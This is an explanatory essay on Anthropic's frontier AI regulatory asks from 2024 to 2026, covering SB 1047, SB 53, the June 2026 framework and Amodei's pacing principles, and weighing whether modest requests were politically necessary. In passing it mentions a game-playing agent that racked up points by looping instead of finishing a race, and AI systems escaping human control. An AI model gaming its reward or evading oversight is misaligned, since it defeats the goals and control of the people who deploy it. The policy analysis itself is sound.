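# The political feasibility defense of Anthropic's light-touch policy asks

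## What has Anthropic asked governments for, and why do the asks need defending?

The leaders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, have warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until the middle of 2026, however, the rules they sought mostly required AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, and to tell the authorities when something went badly wrong. According to the political feasibility defense, Anthropic asked for modest rules because stronger ones could not pass, and because modest rules prepare the way for stronger ones.

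The rules in question apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators usually identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Transparency rules require these companies to publish their safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents. When Anthropic proposed such rules for the whole United States in July 2025, Axios described transparency as "a light-touch way to approach policy". The label fits because the rules require a company to show what it does about safety but do not set the level of safety it must reach.

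### The risk estimates and the charge of mismatch

The defense responds to the criticism that Anthropic's requests are too modest for the risk. Critics argue that someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in four should ask for rules that lower that chance, and that a law requiring companies to describe their precautions does not by itself improve those precautions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly estimated the odds that AI will go badly. In July 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted him as guessing that things would go really well but seeing a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that on 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something close to it. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really,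 really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His answer was broader and vaguer than the question, and could include outcomes that people survive.

His co-founder Ben Mann was less gloomy. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann put the chance of an "X-risk or extremely bad outcome" at "between 0 and 10 percent". (X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future.) That range includes zero, so it would be wrong to treat 25% as a company position.

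In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His estimate is more specific than Amodei's because it covers only extinction and a fixed period. He also called current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). By then Anthropic had begun to ask for more than disclosure, so the charge of a mismatch in 2025 has to rest on the earlier figures.

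Amodei's own estimate of the odds seems to have changed little in the meantime. The summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a Bloomberg interview from June 2026, gives his estimate as a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse. Anthropic's requests to governments changed a great deal that same month.

### Disclosing a plan and meeting a standard

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a transparency rule, the developer must publish a plan that says how it will test for that danger and what it will do if the results are bad. It breaks the law if it publishes nothing or lies about what it did. Some transparency laws also penalize a developer that departs from its own plan. But the developer chooses the tests and decides which results count as bad, so it can stay within the law by honestly following a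 weak plan.

Under a standard, someone other than the developer decides how much risk is too much. A regulator, or a tester it licenses, examines the model and compares the result with the legal limit on risk. A developer whose model exceeds that limit has to fix it or keep it off the market, even if the developer has disclosed the risk candidly. Aircraft makers in the United States work under rules of this kind, which is why aviation often comes up in the argument. Axios compared the extinction estimates to a Boeing safety chief announcing one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Amodei had named the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation three months earlier, in June 2026.

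In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. A published plan becomes a set of promises, which a law can make binding, and publication gives outsiders something to criticize. But a transparency rule still lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The 2025 asks: a transparency framework and SB 53

Anthropic set out its first full proposal in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* on 7 July 2025. It was a template that could be used at the federal, state or international level, and the company wanted it to stay "lightweight and flexible".

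The proposal would have covered only the largest developers. Anthropic did not fix the cutoffs but gave examples, such as annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. A covered company would have had four main duties. It would write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from a model acting on its own against its makers' intentions. It would publish the framework on a public website and certify its compliance. With each new model it would publish a system card summarizing the tests, results and safeguards, and it would update the card after any substantial revision. It could redact sensitive material from both documents.

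The fourth duty was not to lie about compliance, and whistleblower protection depended on it. Existing law already protects many employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. An employee who reports that the employer is ignoring a voluntary safety policy may have no such protection, since no law has been broken. Anthropic reasoned that making false statements about the framework illegal would trigger existing whistleblower protections.

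The proposal would not have let a government stop a model's release or tell a company which tests to run. Anthropic described its approach as deliberately not "heavily prescriptive" and pointed out that it and its main competitors already published documents of this kind. The law would have made the practice compulsory so that no company could withdraw its disclosures later.

Two months afterwards the company backed an actual bill. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was the work of State Senator Scott Wiener, whose earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. In its endorsement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) listed what SB 53 would require of large developers:

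- a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, with financial penalties for failing to honor the commitments in it;
- a public transparency report, with a summary of the risk assessments, before the release of a powerful new model;
- a report to the state within 15 days of a critical safety incident;
- confidential summaries, also to the state, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that the company uses only internally;
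- protection for whistleblowers who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public.

The statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which dangers a company has to write about, but not how likely such an event may be before the company must withhold the model.

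SB 53 was somewhat stronger than the July template, mainly because of the incident reports and the disclosures about internal models. In its endorsement, Anthropic still asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards and that regulators be able to update the rules. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models.

Newsom signed the bill that autumn, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Shortly before then, Anthropic renewed its call for a federal transparency law along the lines of its July proposal, adding an explicit ban on punishing employees who raise concerns. It also supported New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei counts both as transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As the same essay shows, "light-touch" describes only what Anthropic wanted from AI developers. Throughout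 this period the company was also asking Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips, a much heavier intervention.

### June 2026: outside testing and a power to block

Anthropic's asks changed with Amodei's essay of June 2026. Of transparency laws, chip controls and the collection of data on jobs, he wrote: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He thought it was now time for binding regulation. In its own announcement, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company similarly called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Since then, the political feasibility defense has served partly to explain why Anthropic asked for so little before June 2026, and it bears less directly on what the company wants now.

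Anthropic (2026) details its requests in the Advanced AI Framework, which it wrote mainly with the federal government in mind. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies the framework would cover.

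These developers would have to test their models for danger in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development, which Anthropic includes because it could speed up the other three. The 2025 disclosure duties would remain and expand. Companies would certify every year that they had followed their safety frameworks and publish a report every six months on the risk that remains after their safeguards, including risk from models they use only in-house.

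Outside evaluation is the first real departure. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question the company about its safeguards. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. Because a developer might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

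The second departure is a way to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic offers this part as a menu of options. In the version it spells out, a government agency would look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
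4. The risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. The first three violations concern procedure. The fourth is a substantive standard, since a developer could publish everything, follow its own plan fully and still lose the right to deploy.

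Anthropic described possible limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, and it might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own judgment of the risk. The company also accepted that policymakers might "begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as AI advanced. Amodei was firmer in the essay, where he wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed".

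### November 2026: five principles

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he went further still with an "early outline" of federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

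The first two principles resemble the June framework but apply earlier in a model's life. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when it put one on sale. Government agencies or testers they license would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Under the third principle, independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company and check whether its safety practices work as it describes.

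The speed limit has no counterpart in the earlier asks. Amodei worries about "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule, applied from January 2027 to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day version as an experiment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

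The fifth principle, pacing, is the broadest. It calls for legislation to moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). It does not call for a halt, and in the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Preemption

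Any request for a federal law raises the question of what happens to existing state laws. A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. If Congress enacted the 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, California could still demand a report within five days. No state could set a shorter deadline if Congress made 15 days a ceiling. The choice matters a great deal for transparency rules, because a weak federal law with a ceiling could override stronger state laws and put little in their place.

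Anthropic said in its SB 53 endorsement that it would rather see frontier AI safety handled federally than through a "patchwork" of state rules. But Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 push in Congress that would have barred state AI regulation and put no federal rules in its place. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless it passes a federal regime at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic argued, the federal law should displace state rules only on the functions it takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and leave matters like child safety and consumer protection to the states.

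In November Amodei went further, writing that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) and that states should be free to do more in most areas. He added that complying with such a law should not protect an AI company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

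## What is the argument for asking for less?

Anthropic's leaders have given several reasons for asking for disclosure before anything stronger, and only some of them concern what a legislature would pass. The others would justify asking for less even if lawmakers were ready to pass more.

### Information before the crisis

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and former technology journalist, defended disclosure in a speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California. He published the text, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (October 2025).

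Clark begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One of his examples is an AI agent that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The agent played a boat-racing game but never finished the race, because it earned points by circling back to hit the same high-score barrel, setting itself on fire each time. Clark thinks developers face the same problem when they try to train a language model to be helpful. He also worries that AI systems now write some of the code for their successors.

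His policy advice is mild by comparison. He wants AI experts to spend less time persuading people about bioweapons and self-improving systems and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. People should then demand information about whatever worries them. Those who fear for their jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and those worried about mental health and child safety should force the companies to monitor for harm and share what they find. On misaligned AI, systems whose goals differ from what people want, his advice is "Force us to publish details on this." None of these demands would require a company to change or withhold a model.

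Clark expects more drastic measures to become possible later, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover [political protection] for more ambitious things". He is sure some crisis will come, and he wants policy ideas and "a pre-existing transparency regime" to be ready for it. Lawmakers who already had years of test results and incident reports could write an emergency law with some idea of what had gone wrong.

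This reasoning works for dangers that cause a smaller disaster first. A legislature could still respond after a cyberattack shut down hospitals, but it might not be able to after an AI system escaped human control.

In the speech, Clark argues for having information early, which would make sense even in a legislature willing to pass stronger bills. He does not discuss vote counts or say that stronger bills cannot pass. The speech also won praise from critics of Anthropic's lobbying. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "a sincere, excellent speech" in *AI #138 Part 2*, and a year later he condemned the company's draft federal bill.

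### Where the claim about feasibility appears

The claim comes mainly from Amodei, who said in June 2026 that the earlier asks had "felt like all that was possible". He explained that anyone who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that most policymakers and companies saw no reason to regulate it. He was firmer in a December 2026 post on X, saying that Anthropic had sought the strongest AI safety legislation it thought achievable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

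Anthropic was already thinking this way in October 2024, when *The case for targeted regulation* called for a proposal that "a critical mass of stakeholders can get behind" and observed that SB 1047 had failed to attract that support. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and "judicious regulation". He blamed the money at stake, which he put at trillions of dollars a year.

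In an April essay in *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) describes the difficulty from the lawmaker's side. He imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, inflation and several terrorist plots when a worried young person with a PhD announces that something like a god will arrive in two years. The policymaker's staff have no time to learn about AI, and the experts contradict one another. Passing a law means building a large coalition and using up political favors, while companies fight the bill or try to bend it to their advantage. If the law works, it prevents a disaster that few people expected, so the policymaker gets little credit.

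Clark concluded that most policy moves would look "wildly unsatisfying relative to the scale of the problem". That explains why strong AI laws are politically risky for legislators to pass, but it does not establish that any particular bill could not have passed.

### Not knowing what to require

Amodei's other reason, which he gave in June 2026, is that AI's radical effects had not yet appeared, so the right policies would have been hard to design "even if there had been the will to act".

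Amodei wrote that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but was less sure what form the risks would take, or how to test for them and reduce them. In his view, a law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He based this partly on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. When Anthropic committed to a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, items that mattered little could take up "95% of our compliance efforts", while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

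The January essay makes this argument most fully. Amodei recommended "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones. He would go further only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. Disclosure would provide that evidence, and could also show that a feared danger was absent. He thought biological weapons were closest to meeting both conditions and that it might soon be time for a targeted law on them. He also argued for restraint on moral grounds, because regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the risks and "there is some chance they are right".

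Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, welcomed this part of the argument. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) called it "a necessary rebuke to the vibes-based policymaking" he had seen in state capitols. His examples included proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knew whether the reminders would help, and the bills often included no way to find out. He also advised some skepticism about Amodei, given Amodei's financial stake in Anthropic. Frazier wants light regulation because he thinks it is better policy, so his support is little evidence for the claim that stronger rules were desirable but could not pass.

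Amodei's two reasons would have justified different requests if congressional leaders had offered in 2025 to pass any AI bill he drafted. He should have asked for mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous models if votes had been the only obstacle, but he should still have asked for disclosure if the obstacle was ignorance.

Some evidence suggests that ignorance mattered. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had taken the same cautious, evidence-based approach both when talk of AI risk was popular and after it became unpopular. A company asking for as much as it could get would have asked for more when the topic was popular.

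But in its 2024 post, Anthropic warned that "Transparency alone does not guarantee robust policies". It also wanted regulation to push companies toward effective safety practices. One option it mentioned was to have regulators specify the standards a safety plan must meet, though it was unsure which mechanism would work best. Eight months later, it proposed a federal framework that included only the disclosure part. Experts knew no less about AI risk by then, so politics is the likelier explanation for the smaller request.

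Not knowing which dangers will matter is also a much stronger argument against some strong rules than against others. Lawmakers have to guess when they write a fixed list of dangerous capabilities into law. They need far less foresight to require that an independent evaluator check a company's claims about its own models, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

### The price of asking for too much

Clark's doubts about bold proposals go back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, when he worked there. OpenAI warned that people might misuse the model and at first released only part of it. Clark (2024) reviewed the decision five years later in *Import AI 375*. The misuses OpenAI had listed, such as misleading news articles and automated spam, had all happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. Clark also thought they had mattered less than OpenAI had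 expected. OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings.

Other groups also responded to the partial release by building and releasing models of similar ability. Clark suspects that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in the normal way. No one could have kept such models scarce for long, because the cost of training one fell, by his rough estimate, from at most $100,000 in 2019 to at most $500 in 2024.

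He concluded that in policy "a little goes a long way", and that advocates should back a few ideas that would be good in any future, such as having governments measure what AI systems can do, rather than rules designed for one predicted future. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licenses to develop AI, a worldwide halt to development, and new agencies that would put compliance barriers in the way of releases. He thought supporters underestimated how unpopular these proposals were. He also disliked them on the merits, writing that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will hold in future.

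These views were tentative. Clark allowed that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, and in a later issue he said he was often unsure about the policy positions he took in public. Even so, these views make it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders all wanted licensing in 2024 and held back only because it could not pass.

Amodei also worries about backlash. He wrote in January 2026 that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The reaction, he said, left the issue polarized and gridlocked. Clark wrote that people who expect AI to end the world often fail to notice "how completely crazy they sound". If Amodei and Clark are right, advocates who ask for too much lose the current bill and are taken less seriously on the next one.

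Advocates can also lose trust by understating a danger. Clark told Thompson (2026) in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* that the technology industry had lost "huge amounts of trust" by making overly rosy predictions. A lawmaker who hears a company warn of catastrophe and then ask for published safety plans might reasonably conclude that the company does not believe its own warning.

### The argument step by step

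Put together, the case for the light-touch asks runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and preventing one will eventually take binding law.
2. Until about mid-2026, legislatures would not have passed much more than disclosure rules.
3. Nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write stronger rules well.
4. People who demand strong rules too early provoke opposition and lose credibility.
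5. Disclosure rules can pass, and they do some good by themselves.
6. Disclosure rules make stronger laws more likely and better designed, because they provide evidence and a legal base to build on.
7. Stronger laws can still arrive in time.
8. Therefore a company that fears a catastrophe should ask for disclosure first and for more later.

Most of Anthropic's safety-minded critics accept the first premise. The second and third are Amodei's two reasons, and either could justify a modest request if the other failed. No other premise can replace the claim that stronger laws can still arrive in time, and Anthropic's own statements cast doubt on it. In October 2024 the company urged governments to act within eighteen months, which meant by the end of April 2026, and warned that "The window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." It feared that delay would lead to "knee-jerk regulation".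 In June 2026 Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which is as much a reason not to wait long as it is to wait for evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong law is worth 100 points and a light one 10, and that an advocate can ask for only one of them now. A strong law that passes later is also worth 100, in addition to anything a light law has already achieved.

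If the advocate asks for the strong law, it has a 5% chance of passing, which is worth 5 points on average. In the 95% of cases where it fails, there is a 20% chance of a strong law later, which adds 19 points, for a total of 24.

If the advocate asks for the light law, it passes 60% of the time, which contributes 6 points directly. Suppose passing it also raises the chance of a strong law later from 20% to 35%. That 35% chance adds 21 points. In the 40% of cases where the light law fails, the chance of a strong law stays at 20%, which adds 8. The total is 35 points, so the modest request has the higher expected value.

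Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Ask for the strong law | Ask for the light law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 24 | 35 |
| The light law cuts the later chance to 10% | 24 | 20 |
| The strong law has a 20% chance now | 36 | 35 |
| The strong law has a 20% chance now, and a later law is worth half as much | 28 | 20.5 |

A light law might reduce the chance of passing a stronger one later if it let legislators feel they had dealt with AI. The later law might be worth half as much if dangerous models were already in use when it passed.

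Several quantities decide the matter:

- **The strong law's chance now.** With the other starting numbers unchanged, the modest request wins as long as this chance is below about 19%. If a later law is worth only half as much, the threshold drops to about 12%.
- **The light law's effect on later laws.** If it has none, the modest request still leads, 26 to 24. It loses once the light law pushes the later chance below about 17%.
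- **The damage done by a failed bold request.** If failure cuts the later chance from 20% to 10%, the value of asking for the strong law falls from 24 to 14.5.

The example also leaves out the obvious tactic of asking for the strong law and settling for the light one. Suppose the light law still has its 60% chance after the strong one fails. The advocate then expects about 38 points, more than the 35 from asking for the light law alone. Asking only for the light law is better only if asking for the strong one first pushes the light law's chance below about 46%. The defense therefore also needs the claim that asking for too much does harm, because low odds for a strong law aren't enough to justify leaving it out of the request.

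Anthropic kept asking for less than it wanted even after its asks grew. In October 2026 its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that its draft federal bill left out some of what the company would "ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz objected that lawmakers would treat such a draft as the company's opening bid.

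## Was a stronger law out of reach, and does asking for one backfire?

The dispute over what could have passed is mostly about California's SB 1047. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. Anthropic's leaders and the bill's supporters still disagree about why it failed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, create a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

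Those parts of the bill resembled the disclosure rules that Anthropic proposed a year later. But the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

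Wiener, the bill's author, still called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### What Anthropic wanted changed

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly committee handling the bill, saying it did not support the current text. It promised to support the bill if the committee made all the amendments it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the committee made only some.

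Anthropic wanted the law to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm occurred. Developers would have to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a poor protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to take part in an attack and so has a duty to try.

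Wiener accepted part of this. He said he had taken "a number of very reasonable amendments", according to Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. A comparison of the July letter with the final text shows how far he went:

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
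| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Main penalties limited to actual harm and imminent threats, but courts could still issue orders earlier |
| Count the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Included |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Dropped |
| Drop the identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
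| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees as whistleblowers | Contractors' workers also protected |

Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He still worried about the audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". Less than two years later, Anthropic proposed making outside evaluation mandatory and letting the government seek a ban on releases.

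The two letters give some support to the feasibility defense. In July Anthropic blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety and said that removing them could broaden support, so it did not invent the political argument later. But most of the July letter is about the bill's merits, not its chances of passing. Anthropic thought the state might "simply be wrong" about which precautions work, and that companies needed room to experiment. Amodei also objected to the bill's content a year later, when he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its tests would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date.

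The August letter is also awkward for Anthropic's later federal proposal. Amodei told Newsom that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so he listed harder incentives, such as stronger liability, as essential to any law. The proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025 had no liability provision, and critics raised the same objection to it that Amodei had made eleven months earlier.

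### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether someone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for a basic task.
- It lacked a basis in an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

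He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

Anthropic's remaining amendments would have met none of these objections, because its own version also singled out the most expensive models. SB 53 did too, and Newsom signed it a year later, with the same 10^26 threshold and a revenue cutoff that narrowed it further. Either he had changed his mind about regulating by size, or that objection had never been decisive. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did not believe at all that Newsom had found the bill not comprehensive enough, and suspected that he had presidential ambitions in mind.

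The bill's sponsors blamed the industry for the veto. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, said the veto showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Wiener complained in the same release that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the text. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, points to the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, gave $200,000 to that campaign and apparently lobbied against the bill. These sources had just lost and were guessing at the governor's motives, so their account is suggestive at best.

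Opponents described their objections as economic. Eight Democratic members of Congress, among them Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, warned Newsom that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). In a follow-up letter to the Assembly speaker, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), these critics acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

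### Did Anthropic's own position decide what was possible?

In early December 2026, Amodei said that the original SB 1047 never had a chance. He was replying on X to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organization that studies AI law. Amodei said Newsom was nearly certain to veto the bill unless a large AI company became at least neutral on it, and that Anthropic's amendments made that neutrality possible.

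Events fit the first half of this account fairly well. Newsom vetoed the softened bill, so he would hardly have signed the harsher one. But the amendments did not win his signature either, even though Anthropic had moved to cautious support by late August and Elon Musk's company xAI also backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The veto does not strictly refute Amodei, who described what it would take to have any chance of a signature and did not promise one. It does mean that supporters gave up part of the bill without getting a law.

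His account also implies that Anthropic had unusual influence. If the veto depended on whether a large AI company came to support the bill, then the bill's chances in July 2024 depended partly on what Anthropic chose to say, and it said that it did not support the bill. The company therefore cannot treat those chances as a political fact that it merely observed. In the worked example above, asking for the strong law became the better choice once its chance of passing rose from 5% to 20%. An early, unqualified endorsement from a leading developer might have raised the bill's chances by that much, or hardly at all.

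There are reasons to think it would have made little difference. Newsom had already disregarded a 29–9 vote in the state Senate and a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, that found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%. Larger companies were lobbying him against the bill. Anthropic was also much smaller then. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, compared with $7 billion nine months later.

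SB 53 offers a rough comparison, since Newsom signed it after Anthropic had endorsed it outright. KQED reported at the time that the company's support might help persuade him. But by then Wiener had also dropped the yearly audits and the ban on risky releases, and based the bill on the findings of an expert group Newsom had appointed after the veto. Any of these changes could explain the signature. It is unclear from the two outcomes whether Newsom would have signed something in between, such as SB 53 with outside audits added.

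Astral Codex Ten quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of SB 1047, who suggested after the veto that safety advocates break the bill into smaller pieces. He named audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce "something sensible". His advice supports asking for less than SB 1047, but it also suggests that outside audits, which Anthropic left out of its 2025 proposal, were open to negotiation.

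### Did the fight over SB 1047 create the backlash?

In the same post Amodei said that overreach by safety advocates had helped create a lasting coalition against AI regulation. He had long worried about this. In August 2024 he told Newsom that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". He thought the bill's supporters had underrated the problem until very late.

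Some of the coalition did form to oppose SB 1047. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* lists OpenAI, Meta, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents. But they had money at stake in any rule that might bind them, and would probably have organized against the next serious bill even without SB 1047. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 then gave opponents of regulation allies in the federal government. Technology companies have since built closer ties with his administration and funded political committees to fight state AI rules. Amodei claims only that overreach helped the coalition form, which is plausible, but the record has no evidence of how much it helped.

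In California, the failed bill, SB 1047, seems to have made the next one easier to pass. The veto led Newsom to convene an expert group, whose report led to SB 53, which became law about a year after SB 1047 died. The fight also brought AI safety groups new allies, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and sympathetic coverage in socialist magazines that had been suspicious of them. The bill did not keep Wiener from winning the November 2026 election to succeed Pelosi in Congress, as reported in The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*, though San Francisco voters had many other reasons to choose him.

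Such new allies could also increase opposition. Ball warned that safety advocates might become "just another generic left-wing cause" if they allied with unions and campaigners against disinformation. That reputation would have hurt them in a Republican Washington, and Trump's advisers soon described Anthropic in much the same way.

### The attempts to bar state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar state AI laws for ten years through a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the year's main tax and spending package. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

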